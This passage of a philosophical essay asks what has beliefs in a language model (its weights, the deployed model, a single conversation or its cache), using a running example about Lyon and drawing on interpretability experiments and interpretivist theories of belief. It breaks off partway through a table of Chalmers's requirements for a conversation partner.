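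Strictly speaking, the base of a disposition is a property of the thing that has the disposition, as the bonds that explain why a glass breaks are in the glass itself. The base of the belief about Lyon would then be the instance's property of running on these weights, and the file on the disk would be more like the recipe. Shanahan's wording happens to fit this. He suggests that instead of saying ChatGPT thinks something, one could say, at greater length, that ChatGPT's weights predispose it to produce a certain string, which makes ChatGPT the bearer of a disposition that the weights explain.

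A defender of the weights can reply that salt in a sealed jar is soluble even though it needs water to dissolve, and that a file can likewise be disposed to answer "France" even though it needs chips and a prompt to do so. This disposition might depend on what computers exist, since the philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions depend on a thing's surroundings. For example, a key loses the power to open a certain door if a locksmith changes the lock, although nothing in the key has changed. Similarly, a file might be disposed to answer "France" for as long as there are machines that can run it. This view is also practical, because people can say what next week's conversations will imply about Lyon before any of those instances exist, and ascribing one belief to the weights is simpler than ascribing the same belief to millions of instances.

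But sand is disposed to become glass when someone melts it with the right ingredients, and glass is disposed to break, yet nobody thinks sand is fragile. The reply therefore depends on whether loading a file is more like putting salt in water or melting sand. Loading resembles the salt case because the numbers stay the same, whereas melting rearranges the sand. But it also resembles the sand case, because what answers is a new thing, a machine with a context. And if needing other things to produce the answer doesn't matter, the encyclopaedia seems to qualify too, since it is disposed to make its readers say that Lyon is in France.

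The reply is more convincing for the deployed model than for the file, because the deployed model already has chips and software in place and needs only a message to answer, much as salt needs only water to dissolve. The two serious candidates for holding the belief that Lyon is in France are therefore the deployed model and an instance of it. The deployed model would keep the belief between conversations, while an instance would have it only as long as its conversation exists.

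### How weights store facts

If weights are the base of a belief about Lyon, one would like to know which weights they are. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, explains how multiplying numbers can amount to remembering something. Part of a perceptron layer multiplies input numbers x_1, x_2, … by a table of weights, so that output k is

y_k = Σ_i x_i w_ik

One can read the table by columns or by rows. Column k gives the mixture of inputs that produces output k, as when an image network detects a circle by combining edges. Row i contains the weights from input i to every output, and x_i scales them. If input i is the *Michael Jordan* feature, its row may have a large weight for *plays basketball* and another for *Chicago Bulls player*. Beckmann calls this "feature recall". In the simplest case, a single weight encodes the association between two features.

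Beckmann suggests that associations stored in the weights, such as the one from *Lyon* to *is in France*, correspond to dispositional beliefs. This adds a mechanism to Chalmers's division, though Beckmann leaves the details for later work. The mechanism alone doesn't settle whether the weights have these beliefs or are the base of beliefs that instances have, because we would expect to find such associations in the second case too.

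There is also a difficulty that Beckmann points out. Reading by rows and reading by columns are two descriptions of the same arithmetic, so "this weight stores a fact" may be only a convenient way of talking. As a possible test, Beckmann proposes measuring how far one input dominates an output:

CR_k = max_i |w_ik| / Σ_i |w_ik|

If one input has a weight of 0.9 and two others have 0.05 each, the ratio is 0.9, which suggests recall. If ten inputs have equal weights, the ratio is 0.1, which suggests combination. Beckmann has not yet applied the measure to a trained model, and researchers would first have to separate the features, because a single neuron often contributes to several of them.

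In principle, one layer could hold a whole table of facts. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a single perceptron layer can return the right answer for every combination of subject and relation if its width is about three times the number of subjects multiplied by the number of answers. For 1,000 subjects and 100 possible answers, that is 300,000 units. The same layer can also return the subject when given the relation and the answer. The proof does not show that training produces such a layer.

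*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises the usual account of recall in trained models, which has the same three stages as the "Michael Jordan plays" example. In this account, a model given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" gathers the name at the name's last token, adds what the weights encode about her, and extracts "German" at the end of the prompt.

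The 2022 Eiffel Tower experiments by Meng and colleagues seemed to fit this account, but a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored at the place someone edited. Meng and colleagues found a middle layer by tracing activations and then edited it. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that the layers picked out by tracing were largely unrelated to the layers where editing worked best.

Hochman and colleagues offer an explanation based on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and 2,000 factual prompts for each. They first looked for the earliest layer after which the model could answer without further processing the name. On average this was between the fourth and fifth layer in Llama and around the eighth in Qwen. They then tested whether layers before that point could be left out too, by replacing their activations at Merkel's name with activations from the same prompt about Bill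 Gates. If the model still answered "German" instead of "English", the original activations in those layers were not needed.

Most facts needed several layers. The average route had about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial conversion of the tokens into vectors. The route skipped at least one layer in 33% of Llama's cases and 79% of Qwen's. The researchers also found a second, longer route to the same answer in about four fifths of cases. It is not clear whether the models use these longer routes when nobody is interfering with them.

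On this account, an edit works when it changes a necessary step in the route. Its success doesn't show that the information is stored at that step, just as closing the road anywhere between a warehouse and a shop stops deliveries without showing that the goods were at the roadblock.

The layer where tracing locates a fact can also depend on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a paper about a tool for such experiments, reports that tracing located "Paris" at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", at layer 16 for a prompt that placed the tower "in the middle of" somewhere, and at layer 20 for a sentence calling it an iconic structure. These are only a few examples, but they make it harder to assign each fact a single location.

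The mismatch between tracing and editing does not appear in every model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that generate text by filling in masked words instead of always adding the next one. The two methods ranked the layers almost identically in LLaDA, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was only 0.33 in Dream, because editing worked well across a much wider range of layers. Models also differ in which parts of the network they use to recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that Qwen-based models rely heavily on early attention layers, whereas most work on fact editing had focused on perceptron layers.

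The weights can still be the base of a belief, since a base can be spread out, as the bonds that make a glass fragile are. But these results count against thinking of each belief as a separate item in the file. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that edits guided by causal tracing often disturb similar facts that should have stayed the same, which suggests that beliefs about related subjects share weights. The results also support the distinction that Prior and colleagues drew. Llama and Qwen both answer "German" using quite different weights, and a single model may be able to do so by two routes, but the disposition to give the answer is the same in each case.

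### Telling the model to say that Lyon is in Italy

Suppose a user writes, "For the rest of this chat, say that Lyon is in Italy." The user then asks which country Lyon is in, and the model answers "Italy". Either the model has lost the belief that Lyon is in France, or it still has that belief and the instruction stops it from saying so.

Philosophers have a similar problem with dispositions such as fragility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) discusses a simple analysis, on which a thing is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it. A glass in thick packing material wouldn't break if struck, but it still seems fragile. Philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition. Some defend the simple analysis by arguing that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, but only to break when struck without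 the packing.

If the deployed model is the bearer, her instruction is a good example of packing. It comes from outside, it changes no weights, and the answer in his conversation is still "France". If an engineer had edited the weights instead, removing the instruction would not bring back the old answer. In that case, it would be natural to say the model had lost the belief.

If her instance is the bearer, the instruction is harder to classify, because it is part of the text that defines that instance. It is like protective packing inside a glass rather than around it. The philosopher Sungho Choi argues that nothing is fragile if something within it would prevent it from breaking, though several others disagree. Beliefs seem to survive this kind of interference. Someone who has promised to say, as a joke, that Lyon is in Italy has the reason for her answer inside her own head, but she still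 believes that Lyon is in France and would pack a French plug adaptor for a trip there.

The model might show similar signs, such as including 8 May in a list of holidays for the Lyon office or going back to "France" when the user says that the game is over. But a model that kept up the pretence thoroughly would leave 8 May off the list, so its activations may be better evidence. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Sturgeon and colleagues (2026) in which models played historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of truth stayed largely intact, as one would expect if a role masked the belief. But they also report that Lampinen and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations encoding truth that did vary with the persona. A short instruction about Lyon is probably closer to a role than to a change of persona, so "masked" seems the better guess.

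Instructions can also produce the opposite error. If a user tells the model to answer every question with "France", it will correctly answer which country Lyon is in, even if its training text never mentioned the city. Philosophers call this mimicking a disposition. In their example, a styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break if struck, because a man who hates the sound it makes would tear it apart.

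Congdon draws a more sceptical conclusion from how easily prompts change a model's answers. If an instruction to play a villain immediately reverses a model's quasi-beliefs, he argues, calling them psychological states is not much use, and we should speak of predictions that depend heavily on context. This is a reasonable worry about opinions that shift with small changes in the prompt, but less of a worry about Lyon. A bribe or a part in a play can also easily change what a person says, and we don't usually conclude that she had no beliefs.

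How easily a disposition may give way is a matter of degree. The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a thing is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of striking. By analogy, a model would be disposed to place Lyon in France if it did so in response to a suitable proportion of relevant prompts. A standard objection is that there are infinitely many cases, so it is unclear what a proportion of them would be. A language model has a finite number of possible prompts, because it accepts only a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. But nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, so researchers would have to give more weight to the ones people are likely to write, and someone who builds tools for novelists would choose different weightings from someone who builds a travel guide.

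Now suppose that she does not ask the model to pretend, but writes that a treaty transferred Lyon to Italy last week. The model cannot check this. It expresses surprise, leaves 8 May off her list of holidays and suggests that she find an Italian employment lawyer. It is not hiding a French answer behind a pretence, and everything it does in her conversation fits the belief that Lyon is in Italy. The same weights still give "France" in his conversation. If beliefs can belong both to deployed models and to instances, the deployed model believes that Lyon is in France, while the instance in her conversation believes that it is in Italy.

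## What a conversation adds to the weights

When a user tells the model that her office has moved, the weights don't change. Every later difference between her conversation and another user's comes from the text of the two conversations and how the same weights process it.

One could say that the conversation's belief about the office is just the activations the network is computing at the moment. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) come close to this view in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They define a model's beliefs as representations of concepts that arise in response to an input. Suppose a prompt says that, according to the BBC, New York is the capital of France, and then asks for France's capital. Representations of both Paris and New York may arise and compete while the model works out its reply.

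To measure how strong each one is, they copy activations from the reply into a separate run of the model, which describes in words whatever it finds there. They do this for every token of the reply and every layer, and check whether the description names the answer. The dominance of a belief b over a reply g is the share of checks that succeed:

BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| · L)) Σ_i Σ_ℓ ψ(h_{i,ℓ}, b)

Here |g| is the number of tokens in the reply, L is the number of layers, h_{i,ℓ} is the activation vector at token i and layer ℓ, and ψ is 1 if the answer appears and 0 if it doesn't. When the researchers amplified the representation of one answer, the model gave that answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, so these representations affect what it says.

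On this measure, "Lyon" would probably score high while the model is listing the May holidays and close to zero while it is writing the birthday card at turn 20. This is a sensible measure of what is in use, but it leaves out whatever allows the model to come up with 14 July when she asks about July at turn 21.

### The office move in the cache

Each layer computes its keys and values from the vector it receives. In a model with 80 layers, the cache therefore holds keys and values from 80 successive stages of processing the word "Lyon" in her first message. Some of them may already include the information that Lyon is in France, which perceptron layers can add from the weights.

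When she asks about May, attention brings "Lyon" forward from that message. To produce the holiday list, the network could then retrieve the fact that Lyon is in France from the weights again, or it could take it from the cache, where it has been since turn 1. Experiments would be needed to tell which happens, and the answer may vary between models.

A real conversation would probably mention several places. If she also says that her sister works in Turin and her biggest client is in Ghent, the network has to connect her office with Lyon, not Turin. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion weights, on ten tasks of this kind. It found that models use several methods to find the right item. One is to go by the item's position, for example by going to the second pair in the text. This was the prevailing explanation, but the method works well only near the beginning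 and end of a text and becomes unreliable in the middle. Models also use the word paired with the answer (here "office") and a more direct pointer to the answer itself.

The network seems to assemble "the user's office is in Lyon" from several positions in the cache whenever it uses that information, and may not store it as a single entry.

### Content that is not in the transcript

Beckmann and Butlin call the links between positions attention streams. In Llama 3 70B, the 101st token has 64,000 of them. They argue that these streams connect the steps of a conversation far more richly than a transcript could. The number alone doesn't show this, because many of the streams might carry almost nothing useful. Whether they carry anything that affects the replies and that a reader couldn't find in the text matters more than how many there are.

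In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, write a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the features for the planned rhyme there and activated those for a different word, the line ended differently. The same change at other positions had no effect.

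While the model was writing "His hunger", the word "rabbit" appeared nowhere in the text. But the cache contained keys and values from the line break, and Beckmann and Butlin argue that attention streams carried the planned word from there to each new token. They compare this plan to an intention because it forms before the action it guides and brings about. Beliefs differ from intentions but could work the same way. After the user's first message, the cache might encode that her office is in France, even though nobody has mentioned France.

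Activations can even contain information that nobody has asked for. In *Stories in Space* (2026), Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues gave a model stories and asked it after each sentence how happy or sad the story was, on a scale from 0 to 10. They also ran the same stories without questions and recorded the activations at the end of each sentence. Simple probes could predict the model's ratings from these activations, and when the researchers altered the activations, the ratings changed too. The model had apparently worked out the story's mood without being asked, but mood is a fairly general property, so this is only indirect evidence about facts such as the location of an office.

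All of this content depends on the transcript and the weights. Prefilling the same lines with the same weights would produce the plan for "rabbit" again, though a different model might plan to end on "habit". The cache is a bit like the working in a long division, which isn't part of the original problem but which anyone who knows the method can redo.

### Editing what the model has stored

In principle, a network could use its cache only to look up the earlier words, and work out everything else again for each new token. Beckmann and Butlin tested this by changing the cache but not the words. They used Qwen3 32B and a conversation that gradually leads the model to describe itself as conscious. One direction in the model's activations, called the assistant axis, reflects how closely its behavior matches that of the usual helpful assistant. After the model had processed the conversation, they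 shifted the cached keys and values by about 15% along this direction, in layers 32 to 47 and only at the positions of the model's own replies.

They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. They also asked 12 questions about its experience, morality and safety, and collected ten answers to each. Another language model scored the answers from 0, for the ordinary assistant, to 9, for the character that claims to be conscious. With the edit, the average score fell from 5.5 to 2.1.

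A companion experiment suggests that this character was active for only part of the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin forced the model's own replies to stay near the assistant end of the axis and compared this with an ordinary run. During the user's messages, the activations along the axis were nearly identical in the two runs, and the model seemed to be using the axis to represent the user. So the character apparently was inactive during the user's messages and was restored from the cache when the model began to reply. If so, an account that mentions only the current activations leaves out the cached state that restored it.

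Beckmann and Butlin describe these results as preliminary. They come from one model and one conversation, and a score of 2.1 leaves room for other influences, such as the wording of the earlier messages. The edit also changed a broad trait rather than a particular fact. To test the office move in the same way, researchers could find the stored activations at "Lyon" and remove only the information that the city is in France. If 8 May disappeared from the holiday list, the model must have been relying on what it worked out at turn 1, but if the date stayed, the model had probably retrieved the country from the weights again.

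### When the direction for truth reverses

Some researchers hope to read a model's beliefs from a direction in its activations that separates true statements from false ones. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a direction keeps its meaning as a conversation goes on. Most of their experiments used Google's Gemma 3 27B.

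They wrote yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and recorded the activations while the model processed each possible answer. They then trained a classifier to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and measured how well it separated them with a margin:

margin = Σ_i [φ(q_i, a_i⁺) − φ(q_i, a_i⁻)]

where φ is the classifier's score, a_i⁺ is the right answer to question q_i and a_i⁻ is the wrong one. A negative margin means that the wrong answers look "truer" overall than the right ones.

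In a warm-up experiment, the researchers told the model that it was opposite day and added two examples of reversed answers. The margin became negative. But the classifier may have learned only to detect whichever answer the situation called for, so they retrained it with opposite-day examples included. It then had to find a direction that stayed the same whether or not the model was playing the game.

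Even this direction reversed in two longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma had written neither of them, but the researchers gave it the text as if it had. The margin became negative for questions about each conversation's topic and stayed roughly the same for general science questions. The model's answers changed in a similar way. Without any conversation, it answered 99% of the general questions and 78% of the chakra questions correctly. After the chakra conversation, those figures fell to 95% and zero.

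We would expect this pattern if a conversation could give an instance new beliefs about its topic without changing its other beliefs, as in the story about the treaty that transferred Lyon to Italy. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was more likely playing a role. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the activations flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect than conversations. When the researchers added a final turn to the chakra conversation in which the model criticised its earlier answers, the activations moved partway back.

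In the scripted argument, the activations marked different claims as true with each speech, but the instance didn't necessarily change its mind each time, just as someone reading both parts of a play aloud doesn't. To identify the conversation's beliefs, it seems better to ask what the model keeps treating as true when the role changes, which can't be determined from a reading taken at one moment. The role explanation is less convincing for the treaty, because the user there gives the model information rather than a role. An experiment with false news reports would be a better guide to that case.

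The researchers tested only a few conversations, and the 4-billion-weight version of Gemma showed little change. They also recorded the activations after the answer was in the text, so the main results can't show that these activations caused the model's answers.

### The same answer, held more or less firmly

Suppose one user mentions in passing that her office is in Lyon, while another gives the address of her Lyon office, complains about the landlord and describes her walk to work. If either asks the model where her office is, the answer is Lyon. Each then writes, "I'll be at the office in Leeds tomorrow." A human assistant might conclude that the first user's office is actually in Leeds, but would probably assume that the second was visiting another branch.

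Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, studied this difference with coin tosses. They distinguish a belief's content, which is what it predicts now, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that the prediction is worth. (This has nothing to do with the weights of a network, so "evidence weight" is a clearer term.) After k heads in n tosses, an ideal reasoner who started with no preference would give heads a probability of

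p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

on the next toss. One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give 0.5. But if the next toss is heads, the first prediction rises to 0.6 and the second only to about 0.51.

The researchers gave models 64 coin tosses, either as a full list of heads and tails or as a summary of the totals. An ideal reasoner would treat the two alike. They chose lists and summaries that led a model to estimates within 0.02 of each other, then added the same 16 new tosses to each. In four of the six models they ran on their own machines, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a list. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a list as after a summary. Only Qwen3-32B treated the two alike, but it too showed a large gap when asked a different question about the coin.

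To calculate evidence weight, they fitted the equation

p_post = c + aπ + Sκ

where p_post is the model's prediction after the new tosses, π is the proportion of heads in the old evidence and κ is the proportion in the new. The evidence weight is w = m·a/S, where m is the number of new tosses. For an ideal reasoner, 64 tosses would be worth 64. Across nine models, they were worth between 20 and 53 as a list and between 9 and 151 as a summary, and the largest model, with 397 billion weights, did no better than the smallest.

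Li and colleagues suggest that the models don't keep a running count of the evidence behind an answer. Each time a model answers, attention rereads the stored record, and how firmly the model holds the belief depends on what attention retrieves. Several of their experiments support this. In one, they copied the activations from the last few positions of a 64-toss list into an 8-toss list. If those positions contained a running total, the short list would have carried more weight. In Qwen3.8-27B, it was still worth about 2 tosses, compared with 21 for the long list. In Llama-3.1-8B, they hid the first 48 of 64 tosses from everything after the list. The evidence weight fell to 29% of its earlier value, even though the network had processed the last 16 tosses with the first 48 in view.

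They also changed the activations directly, so that a model expected more heads or more tails than its list of tosses justified. In the two smallest models, 16 new tosses removed most of this change, but a neutral passage about a library left it in place. In Qwen3.8-27B, which uses something other than standard attention in three quarters of its layers, the change lasted about as well as an ordinary belief.

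These results are strong evidence against identifying a conversation's belief with the activations at its latest position. Those activations may determine the answer, but how the answer would change with new evidence depends on the whole stored record. The results also qualify the view that attention streams carry rich information, since most of these models seem not to carry forward a tally, even though a model can carry forward a planned rhyme.

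Writing the tally down helps models weigh the evidence accurately. When they reasoned in text before answering, and so put the totals into the context, they gave 64 tosses an evidence weight between 58 and 67, whether the tosses were listed or summarized. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms an evidence weight close to 64, though Claude always reasons before answering. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the evidence weight of a list. These figures may not hold for remarks about offices, which are much harder to count than coin tosses.

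### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that an internal representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Most of their examples are general facts, such as Paris being in France, but one can also apply the conditions to the office move.

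Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about matters on which one would expect the model to have true beliefs. The model's only evidence for the move is what the user said, so a fair test would be whether it correctly represents what she told it. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but decided against it partly because it is hard to say which falsehoods would be reasonable to believe after reading most of the high-quality internet. This is much easier to judge for the office move, because nearly all the evidence is in the transcript.

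Coherence requires the representation to respect logic and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded. If it marks "the office is in Lyon" as true, it should mark "the office is not in Lyon" as false. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes which had scored over 80% on simple facts fell to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences. The coin experiments showed a different kind of incoherence. When Llama-3.1-8B saw a list of 64 tosses, its prediction of the next symbol followed the proportion of heads fairly closely, with a slope of 0.74 where 1 would be perfect. But its estimate of the number of heads in the next hundred tosses hardly followed the list, with a slope of 0.02. The model apparently formed two different beliefs from the same evidence, or formed one belief and used it to answer only one of the questions.

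A representation meets the condition of use if the model relies on it as one relies on a belief when producing its output. Researchers can test this by altering the representation and seeing what the model writes. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues did so for competing answers, and the cache edit was a similar test for a persona. The representation of the office move would meet the condition if changing it from Lyon to Leeds also changed the holidays, the travel advice and the suggested lunch venue. If only the answer to "Where is my office?" changed, the representation would look more like a stored reply than a belief.

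Uniformity is harder to apply. It requires the representation to work the same way across subjects, so that one method can decode beliefs about cities, numbers and people. Herrmann and Levinstein specify that if a direction reversed for some subjects, decoding those subjects would count as using a different method. They don't discuss whether the same method must also work in every conversation.

How widely the method should work depends on what is supposed to have the belief. If it is the deployed model, the method should work in all its conversations, because the belief is supposed to be common to them. If it is an instance, the method need only work within one conversation. Two people's brains presumably encode the location of Lyon somewhat differently, but nobody takes this as evidence that either lacks a belief about it.

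The weaker requirement doesn't remove the difficulty in the chakra conversation, because the mismatch there arises within a single conversation. Even if researchers trained a new classifier on general science questions at the end of that conversation, it would probably still give reversed results for chakras. The instance can be described as having come to believe the claims about chakras, in which case the representation may be uniform after all, or as still taking them to be false, in which case it is not. The classifier's results fit both descriptions, so they can't be used to choose between them.

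Herrmann and Levinstein judge uniformity relative to the available techniques, so their account allows that a better decoder might work across subjects and conversations by taking account of the role the model is playing. They also want uniformity for a practical reason: to discover what a model believes about questions whose answers nobody knows in advance. A company that monitors millions of conversations cannot train a separate probe for each one, so it needs a method that works across conversations even if the beliefs belong to instances.

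### The conversation between turns

After reading the list of holidays, the user goes to lunch. Until she writes again, the model computes nothing for her conversation, which consists of a transcript and perhaps a cache. At two bytes per number, Llama 3 70B's cache for a thousand tokens takes up about 330 megabytes, whereas the text takes up a few kilobytes. The software may therefore delete the cache and rebuild it from the transcript when she comes back.

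The argument about the file of weights applies equally to a paused conversation. While she is at lunch, the transcript and the cached keys and values are as static as the weights. Nothing is using what they encode, so the conversation has no occurrent states.

The weights and the text of a conversation are both inactive until chips apply the weights to the text, and the activity that follows depends on both. It is therefore misleading to contrast inactive weights with an active conversation. Someone who thinks occurrent states belong to the conversation can still say that they belong to it while it is running. But anyone who denies that the weights have standing beliefs because the weights are static must also deny that a paused conversation has them.

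If the cache is still in memory, the paused conversation is much like the idle server. If the software has deleted the cache, the system must run a prefill before it can reply, and she might notice a short delay. A dispositionalist would probably say that the deletion makes no difference to the belief about her office, because the system would still give the same answers to the same questions. The case is harder for someone who thinks that beliefs are stored representations, because the keys and values that encoded the move are gone, and the network cannot use the remaining English sentence until a prefill turns it back into activations.

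Such a person could say that the belief disappears with the cache and comes back with the prefill, but it seems less odd to say that the transcript now stores the belief in another form. Otherwise the belief would come and go with decisions about memory that don't affect what the model writes. The transcript can store the belief only while a deployed model is ready to process it, since a printout in a drawer would be no better a candidate for having beliefs than the encyclopaedia.

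Rebuilding the cache may also repeat occurrent states, because the prefill runs the whole conversation through the network again, including the model's own list of holidays. Beckmann and Butlin accept that if those computations amount to mental states, the states occur again. So if the judgement that 8 May is a holiday in Lyon consists of certain activations, the model makes that judgement again when she returns from lunch, even if she asks about something else.

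## How interpretivists decide what has the beliefs

Researchers can follow the word "Lyon" through a network in great detail and still disagree about what has the belief about the office. Interpretivists start with behaviour instead. They say that something has the beliefs and desires that would make best sense of how it behaves. With people, it is usually obvious whose behaviour to interpret, because each person has one body. A deployed language model talks to thousands of people at once, so an interpretivist must also decide which stretches of text count as the behaviour of a single believer.

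### Making sense of a stranger

In the 1970s the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how we could come to understand someone who speaks an unknown language. If the speaker says "Es regnet" whenever it rains, we can guess what the words mean. But if he says it on a dry day, either we have misunderstood the words or he is wrong about the weather. Davidson proposed assuming that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent, and working out the meanings on that basis. Philosophers call this the principle of charity.

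David Lewis set a similar task in his 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation". Given all the physical facts about a man called Karl, we have to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. One of Lewis's principles is that we should take Karl to believe what someone with his evidence and training ought to believe. Another is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.

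These principles work well for a single conversation. Suppose a user mentions that her office has moved to Lyon. A reasonable believer with that evidence would accept it, and if it also wanted to help her, it would have a good reason to put 8 May on her list of holidays. Now suppose the believer is the deployed model. It has received both users' messages, so it ought to believe that her office is in Lyon and Karl's is in Leeds. But if Karl asks whether any other user has recently moved to Lyon, the model can't tell him. A human assistant with two clients might keep quiet out of discretion, but the model can't answer because the information isn't available in Karl's conversation.

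So the principles seem to favour the instance, although Lewis didn't design them to choose between believers. He told his readers to interpret a person named Karl, and they already knew how to tell Karl apart from other people.

Daniel Dennett's version leaves more room for this choice. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he says we can predict a chess computer from the physics of its circuits, from its program, or by assuming that it wants to win and believes its queen is in danger. He calls the last method the intentional stance, and he thinks anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way has beliefs. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he compares beliefs to patterns in an array of dots. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the dots is shorter than a list of every dot, even if that description gets a few of them wrong.

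An interpretivist can therefore look for the pattern first and use it to identify the believer. Beckmann and Butlin report that the philosopher Derek Shiller recommends this order for AI systems. No chip corresponds to a single conversation, but an interpretivist who starts with the pattern, rather than by asking what a piece of hardware believes, can accept that the pattern runs across many machines.

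### Which behaviour belongs together

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin by defending the view that a model is a cultural technology, like a printing press or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written. Even a new sentence could inherit its meaning from human text. They find it harder to explain how a model could use a new name for something new, because the name has no earlier use from which to inherit its meaning. Interpretivism would solve this problem, because the model could then have its own beliefs and intentions, including the intention to use the name for that thing.

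On the interpretivism that Lederman and Mahowald describe, a belief requires a pattern in the system's overall behaviour, but not consciousness or a particular neuron that stands for the belief. But "overall behaviour" could mean the whole of one conversation or everything that a deployed model writes in a day.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take up this choice in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, a manuscript from 2025. As Beckmann and Butlin describe Goldstein and Lederman's approach, we should look for entities that we can predict successfully by ascribing coherent and fairly simple sets of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. A good interpretation is accurate (its predictions come true), powerful (presumably, it covers many situations) and tractable (simple enough for people to use).

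These criteria conflict. If we treated each reply as coming from a separate believer, we could interpret every reply accurately, but we could learn nothing about the believer at turn 21, when the user asks about July, from the one at turn 2, which listed the May holidays. If we treated all the conversations as coming from one believer, we would have plenty of behaviour to interpret but would often be wrong about where "the user's office" is. A conversation seems about the right size, and Goldstein and Lederman conclude that we can't adequately predict whole models by ascribing beliefs and desires to them.

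In a comment on the Substack newsletter pauldfr, Goldstein also suggests that each conversation is its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires. He worries that much of the talk about language models playing roles comes from "a misguided attempt" to find a single set of beliefs and desires for the whole model.

We can predict very little from a belief without knowing what the believer wants. Frankish (2024) observes in *What are large language models doing* that people converse for reasons. We ask a question, for example, because we want to know something and believe the other person may know it. Likewise, the belief that her office is in Lyon leads to a useful list of holidays only if the believer wants to help. A believer who wanted her to miss a day off would use the same belief to leave 8 May off the list.

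Goldstein and Lederman call their account of what instances want "HHH+0". The three Hs stand for helpful, honest and harmless, qualities that developers try to instil late in training. Instances also pursue goals that the prompt gives them. If a user asks for help planning a surprise party for a colleague, her instance may want to keep the party secret from him, while the instance he is using has no such aim. Beckmann and Butlin object that a conversation can lead a model to adopt quite different values without any explicit instruction. This is one reason they consider personas as possible bearers of beliefs.

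Goldstein and Lederman ascribe the HHH desires to instances, even though nearly all instances share them. So on their view, an attitude does not belong to the model just because many instances share it.

They also hold that these are real beliefs and desires. In the comment, Goldstein argues that tectonic plates exist if and only if they belong to the best theory of geology, and that beliefs likewise exist if they belong to the best theory of behaviour, even if no structured representation inside the system corresponds to them. The newsletter's author replied that we accept tectonic plates because we think they cause earthquakes and mountains, so they are more than a convenient way to organise the data. The author left open whether the same reasoning could support beliefs without internal representations.

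### Quasi-beliefs and the Roomba

Chalmers wants to use this kind of interpretation without defending it as a theory of belief. In a passage that Congdon quotes, he notes that most philosophers don't think behaving the right way is enough to believe something. He therefore defines a quasi-belief exactly as an interpretivist defines a belief, but doesn't claim that quasi-beliefs are beliefs. He calls this approach quasi-interpretivism.

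Chalmers admits that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, may have a map of the flat it cleans. We can interpret it as believing that the flat has a certain shape and wanting to cover all of it, so it has a quasi-belief and a quasi-desire. Congdon adds that we could say ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, quasi-desires to know more about the person typing. He thinks a concept that applies so widely doesn't help much, because it doesn't distinguish ELIZA from a modern language model.

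*AI Wellbeing* raises the worry that some versions of interpretivism might credit thermometers with beliefs. According to the paper, interpretivists like Dennett reply that something has beliefs only if describing it that way explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact would. A thermometer fails this test because the expansion of its liquid as it warms already explains everything it does. The Roomba is a closer case, since its designers can predict what it will do from its map and its route-planning program. For a language model, the alternative would be to follow billions of multiplications, and nobody could predict a list of holidays that way in practice.

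The low standard for quasi-beliefs also affects what counts as having them. If a Roomba can have quasi-beliefs with little more than a map and a route, it is hard to see why a deployed model couldn't have at least a few. Asked which country Lyon is in, the model gives much the same answer in nearly every conversation. An interpretivist who wants to deny that the model has any beliefs needs a stricter standard than the one the Roomba meets.

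### Five requirements for a conversation partner

Chalmers is mainly concerned with what people talk to when they talk to a language model. Beckmann and Butlin list five requirements he sets for this interlocutor. The examples on the right apply them to the conversation about Lyon.

| Requirement | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interactivity | It actually processes the inputs and produces the outputs that it seems to | It takes in her question and writes the list |
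| Persistence | It lasts through the conversation | What answers at turn 21 is what she told about the move at turn 1 |
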